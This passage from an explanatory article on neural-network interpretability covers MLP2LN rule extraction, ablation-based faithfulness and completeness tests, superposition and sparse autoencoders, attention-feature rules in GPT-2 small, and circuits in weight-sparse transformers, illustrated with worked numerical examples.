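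C-MLP2LN avoids the objection because it builds its network from scratch, so there is no original network to explain. Anyone who uses the logical network instead of a black box has rules that describe the system exactly. This works when the rules are accurate enough, which they were not for the hepatobiliary disorders.

### Different rules from different starts

The same dataset can lead to several logical networks. On the appendicitis data, different random starts produced one rule set using the tests MNEA and MBAP and another using WBC1 and MBAP. They misclassify nine and eleven of the 106 patients, respectively, so by the bounds above they disagree about at least two patients and possibly as many as 20.

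Duch and colleagues count this variety among the advantages of neural methods, which can produce "different but equivalent sets of rules". The two appendicitis sets are equivalent only in having similar accuracy. Each can describe its own network exactly, but they conflict as descriptions of the disease. A doctor who saw only the first set might conclude that MNEA matters and WBC1 does not.

Citing the statistician Leo Breiman, Duch and colleagues also warn in the 2000 paper that most classifiers are unstable, so slightly different training data lead to significantly different rules. They consider such rules nearly uninformative and potentially misleading. Training the network many times and counting how often each condition reappears would show which conditions depend on the data and which on the starting weights. The mushroom rules on smell and spore colour passed a similar test with much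 smaller training samples.

### Testing a rule by altering the network

A claim about how a network computes its answers can be tested by changing part of the network and checking whether the result is as predicted, even when the answers alone are not enough to test it. For example, a setosa neuron that joins "petal length small" and "petal width small" by AND gives the same answers on all 150 flowers as one that joins them by OR. But if the petal-length condition is held at false, the OR neuron still recognises every setosa from its petal width, while the AND neuron recognises none.

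The OR neuron also shows how such a test can mislead. Removing either the petal-length or the petal-width condition alone changes no answer, so an experimenter who tests them only separately could conclude that the neuron uses neither. But removing both stops it from recognising any setosa. Researchers who study circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour, therefore test both whether the circuit can produce the behaviour without the rest of the network and whether the rest can produce it without the circuit.

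*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives a definition of each. Let m be some measure of performance. An experimenter removes a part by mean ablation, which holds its output at its average over many examples. The faithfulness of a circuit is

(m with only the circuit working − m with nothing working) / (m of the full network − m with nothing working)

Completeness has the same form, except that its first term is the network's performance without the circuit. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better.

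Suppose the proposed circuit is the petal-length connection of the OR neuron, which has a threshold of 1, and m is the share of setosas that the neuron recognises. A third of all flowers have small petals, so ablation replaces a condition's value with 1/3. With only the petal-length connection working, a setosa gives 1 + 1/3, which reaches the threshold, so m is 1. With both conditions ablated, the sum is 2/3 and m is 0. The faithfulness is therefore 1. Without the petal-length connection the sum is again 1/3 + 1, so the completeness is also 1, the worst possible value. The petal-length connection is enough to recognise setosas, but the circuit leaves out the other connection that the neuron uses.

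Mean ablation also has a weakness, because it sets a true-or-false condition to 1/3, a value the condition never takes. Ablating all three conditions of an OR neuron would activate it, since 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 reaches the threshold of 1. We would learn little from this about how the network behaves in normal use.

Several explanations may pass even strict tests of this kind. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small perceptrons on logical functions and checked every candidate explanation. Their main example computes exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three units. Many parts of this network could compute the function perfectly on their own, and many of those parts had several consistent interpretations of what their units represent.

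Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from a candidate algorithm. They matched each of its intermediate steps to a group of units, then changed the step and the units together. Interchange accuracy is the share of these changes after which the algorithm and the network give the same output. They tried only two algorithms, and both scored perfectly in the same network, each at several locations.

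Spare units probably explain part of this ambiguity, because exclusive-or needs only two units in one layer and this network had six units in two layers. With a graded unit, the experimenter can also choose which outputs count as 0 and which as 1. Pruning and steep slopes reduce both sources of ambiguity. In networks A and B, both hidden units are necessary and each has only two possible outputs. Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. If the purpose is to predict or control a network, several explanations that do this equally well may be acceptable.

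### Units with several meanings

MLP2LN's rules are readable because their conditions refer to named measurements. But most of today's large language models are transformers, which receive text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. Each token enters a transformer as a long list of numbers without individual meanings. Attention heads then copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, ordinary layers of neurons process it, and these two steps repeat many times.

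A single unit inside such a model often responds to several unrelated things. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. Suppose two units have to represent three features of program code as follows:

| Feature present | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| quotation mark | 1 | 0 |
| bracket | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| comment | −0.5 | −0.87 |

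A value of −0.5 in the first unit can mean either a bracket or a comment. A value of 0 in the second can mean a quotation mark, none of the three features, or a bracket and a comment together. The next layer can still detect a bracket, because −0.5 times the first unit plus 0.87 times the second gives 1 for a bracket and −0.5 for a comment or a quotation mark. But a condition on the first unit alone, such as "the first unit is below −0.25", cannot distinguish a bracket from a comment, even with a steeper slope, because the unit has the same value for both.

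Researchers try to recover the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express the values of many units as a sum of a few features from a much larger list. A rule can then refer to features instead of units, but it describes the autoencoder's version of the values, which leaves out whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce.

### Rules for the attention heads of GPT-2 small

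In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) derived rules of this type for GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. They trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on the output of every attention head and looked for rules that predict when each feature is active. Each rule concerns a pair of input features, one at an earlier token and one at the current token. The autoencoder for the inputs has 24,576 features, so there are about 600 million possible pairs. The program keeps the 100 earlier features that promote the output most strongly and, for each of them, the 100 current features that attend to it most, which leaves 10,000 pairs to rank.

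The simplest rules are skip-grams, which require one token somewhere before another. One output feature becomes active when "then" follows an earlier "If". An absence rule describes what prevents a feature from becoming active. For example, another output feature becomes active at the end of a web address, where "com" follows "://", unless "twitter" also appears. A counting rule depends on how often something, such as the word "games", occurs.

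Absence rules arise because an attention head divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens, so a token that attracts attention takes it from the others. Suppose "://" has a strength of 4 and all the other tokens together have a strength of 1. Then "://" receives 80% of the attention. If "twitter" is added with a strength of 5, that share falls to 40%, and the output feature loses half of its support. Examples that activate the feature do not reveal this effect, because they lack the inhibiting token.

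Friedman and colleagues report that around 100 skip-gram rules describe most of the features well. The fit is worse in the higher layers, which also need more rules. Across all layers, most of the features with skip-gram rules have an inhibiting token. In the first layer, the share of features with one is over a fourth according to the paper's abstract and over a third according to its introduction.

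Researchers tested the absence rules by intervention. For features in the first layer, they took texts that satisfy a skip-gram rule and inserted one to four copies of the inhibiting word at the beginning. The average activation fell with each added copy, as the rules predict. This supports the claim that the rules describe the network's computation, although the experiment altered only the input, not the network.

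The test of the skip-gram rules is weaker. For each feature, it uses texts that activate the feature most strongly and an equal number of random texts that do not activate it. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this inflates precision, the share of predicted activations that are correct. Suppose a list of rules detects 90% of a feature's occurrences and wrongly responds to 2% of other texts. On the balanced test, its precision is 0.90/0.92, or 98%. If the feature occurs in only 1% of ordinary texts, the rules correctly detect it in 0.9% of all texts and wrongly respond to almost 2%, so their precision is only 31%.

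### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

The approach most similar to MLP2LN trains the language model itself to be readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number kept during the first half of training, to about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. They also tried L0 gates like those of Bergamin and colleagues, but these gave slightly worse predictions at every level of sparsity. Unlike MLP2LN, their method lets the remaining weights take any value.

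They then looked for the circuits behind 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a second optimisation removed as many nodes (neurons or similarly small parts) as possible, while requiring the remaining circuit to give the right answer a probability of about 86% on average. Among models that predicted equally well, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary dense ones.

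The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first layer responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark. The rule "close a string with the mark that opened it" was obvious beforehand, but the circuit shows how the model follows it. Mean-ablating everything outside the circuits preserved performance on the tasks, while ablating only the circuits severely damaged it.

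A second circuit closes a list with one bracket if it is flat and with two if it is nested. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. The rule "count how many lists are open" could describe the circuit's answers without describing how it computes them.

Suppose the signal is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere. After 20 tokens, the signal averages 1/20 = 0.05 in a flat list and 2/20 = 0.10 in a nested list, so a threshold of 0.075 separates them. After 40 tokens, the nested list also averages 0.05, so the model should treat it as flat. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make a flat list look nested. Gao and colleagues found both errors in the complete model, and the error on long lists also occurred in dense models of similar ability. A rule based on counting can fit ordinary lists well but predicts neither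 error.

These circuits are less transparent than an MLP2LN network. Each took a researcher roughly a day to understand, and for the bracket circuit this included removing redundant parts by hand and rescaling others to compensate. Some nodes have several meanings when examined beyond the task. Gao and colleagues also tested whether they could replace every node's output with one of two values, using a smooth function that became a step during training, much like MLP2LN's rising slope. This often worked, but some nodes carry more than two values, such as one in the bracket circuit that distinguishes between no list, a flat list and a nested list.

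Reducing the number of non-zero weights made the circuits smaller but generally made it harder to replace their outputs with two values. MLP2LN pursues fewer weights and binary units together, and nothing in its small networks suggests that these goals might conflict in larger ones.

Gao and colleagues concede that mean ablation is a lenient test. Their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces the output of a supposedly irrelevant node with its outputs on other texts. Causal scrubbing also swaps values that the explanation treats as equivalent, and requires performance to stay the same.

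In a later experiment, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) measured how often small circuits are sufficient but not necessary. It reports circuits for 16 prompts in the style of simple children's stories, chosen because the model gave the next word a probability of at least 80%. With 20 neurons each, 14 of the 16 circuits reached at least 95% faithfulness, but removing the circuit reduced the word's probability to a fifth or less in only 11 cases. For some prompts, other neurons evidently support the same word by a separate route, as the second condition does in the OR neuron for setosa, so a rule read from one of those circuits would be correct but incomplete.

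### Fewer weights and simpler computation

A circuit explains a weight's role in one task, but the same weight may have different roles in others. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) therefore examines weights one at a time in several models, including one from Gao and colleagues. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights could be explained individually, far more than in dense models. Explaining single weights is the closest counterpart in language models to reading a weight of +1 as evidence for a class.

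Removing weights from a network after training may not have the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) compares the circuits of a dense image-recognition transformer with those of pruned versions. In one model, the pruned circuits had a ninth to a third as many weights as the dense ones. But pruned circuits generally included more nodes, so a reader would have more parts to understand, each with fewer connections. At 90% sparsity, the pruned circuits were also slightly less faithful, and the pruned networks had lost almost all their accuracy.

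This result is compatible with that of Gao and colleagues, whose models could adapt to sparsity throughout training. It matters for the narrow version of MLP2LN, which starts from a finished network. Getting readable rules from that version probably requires continued training after pruning, but the rules then describe the retrained network rather than the original.

Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds of network with "bridges", simple maps that translate each layer's values from one model to the other. They trained a sparse model and the bridges together, alongside an existing dense model. The training rewards mixed networks, in which some layers come from the dense model and the rest from the sparse one, for giving the same answers as the dense model. The sparse model therefore has to match the dense model at each layer as well as in its final output. Neither MLP2LN nor a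 fidelity score requires this layer-by-layer match.

Gao and colleagues then tested the connection with an intervention. In the sparse model, they changed the signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. They suggest training bridged models only for narrow but important behaviours, such as deception or refusal, instead of trying to explain a whole large model.
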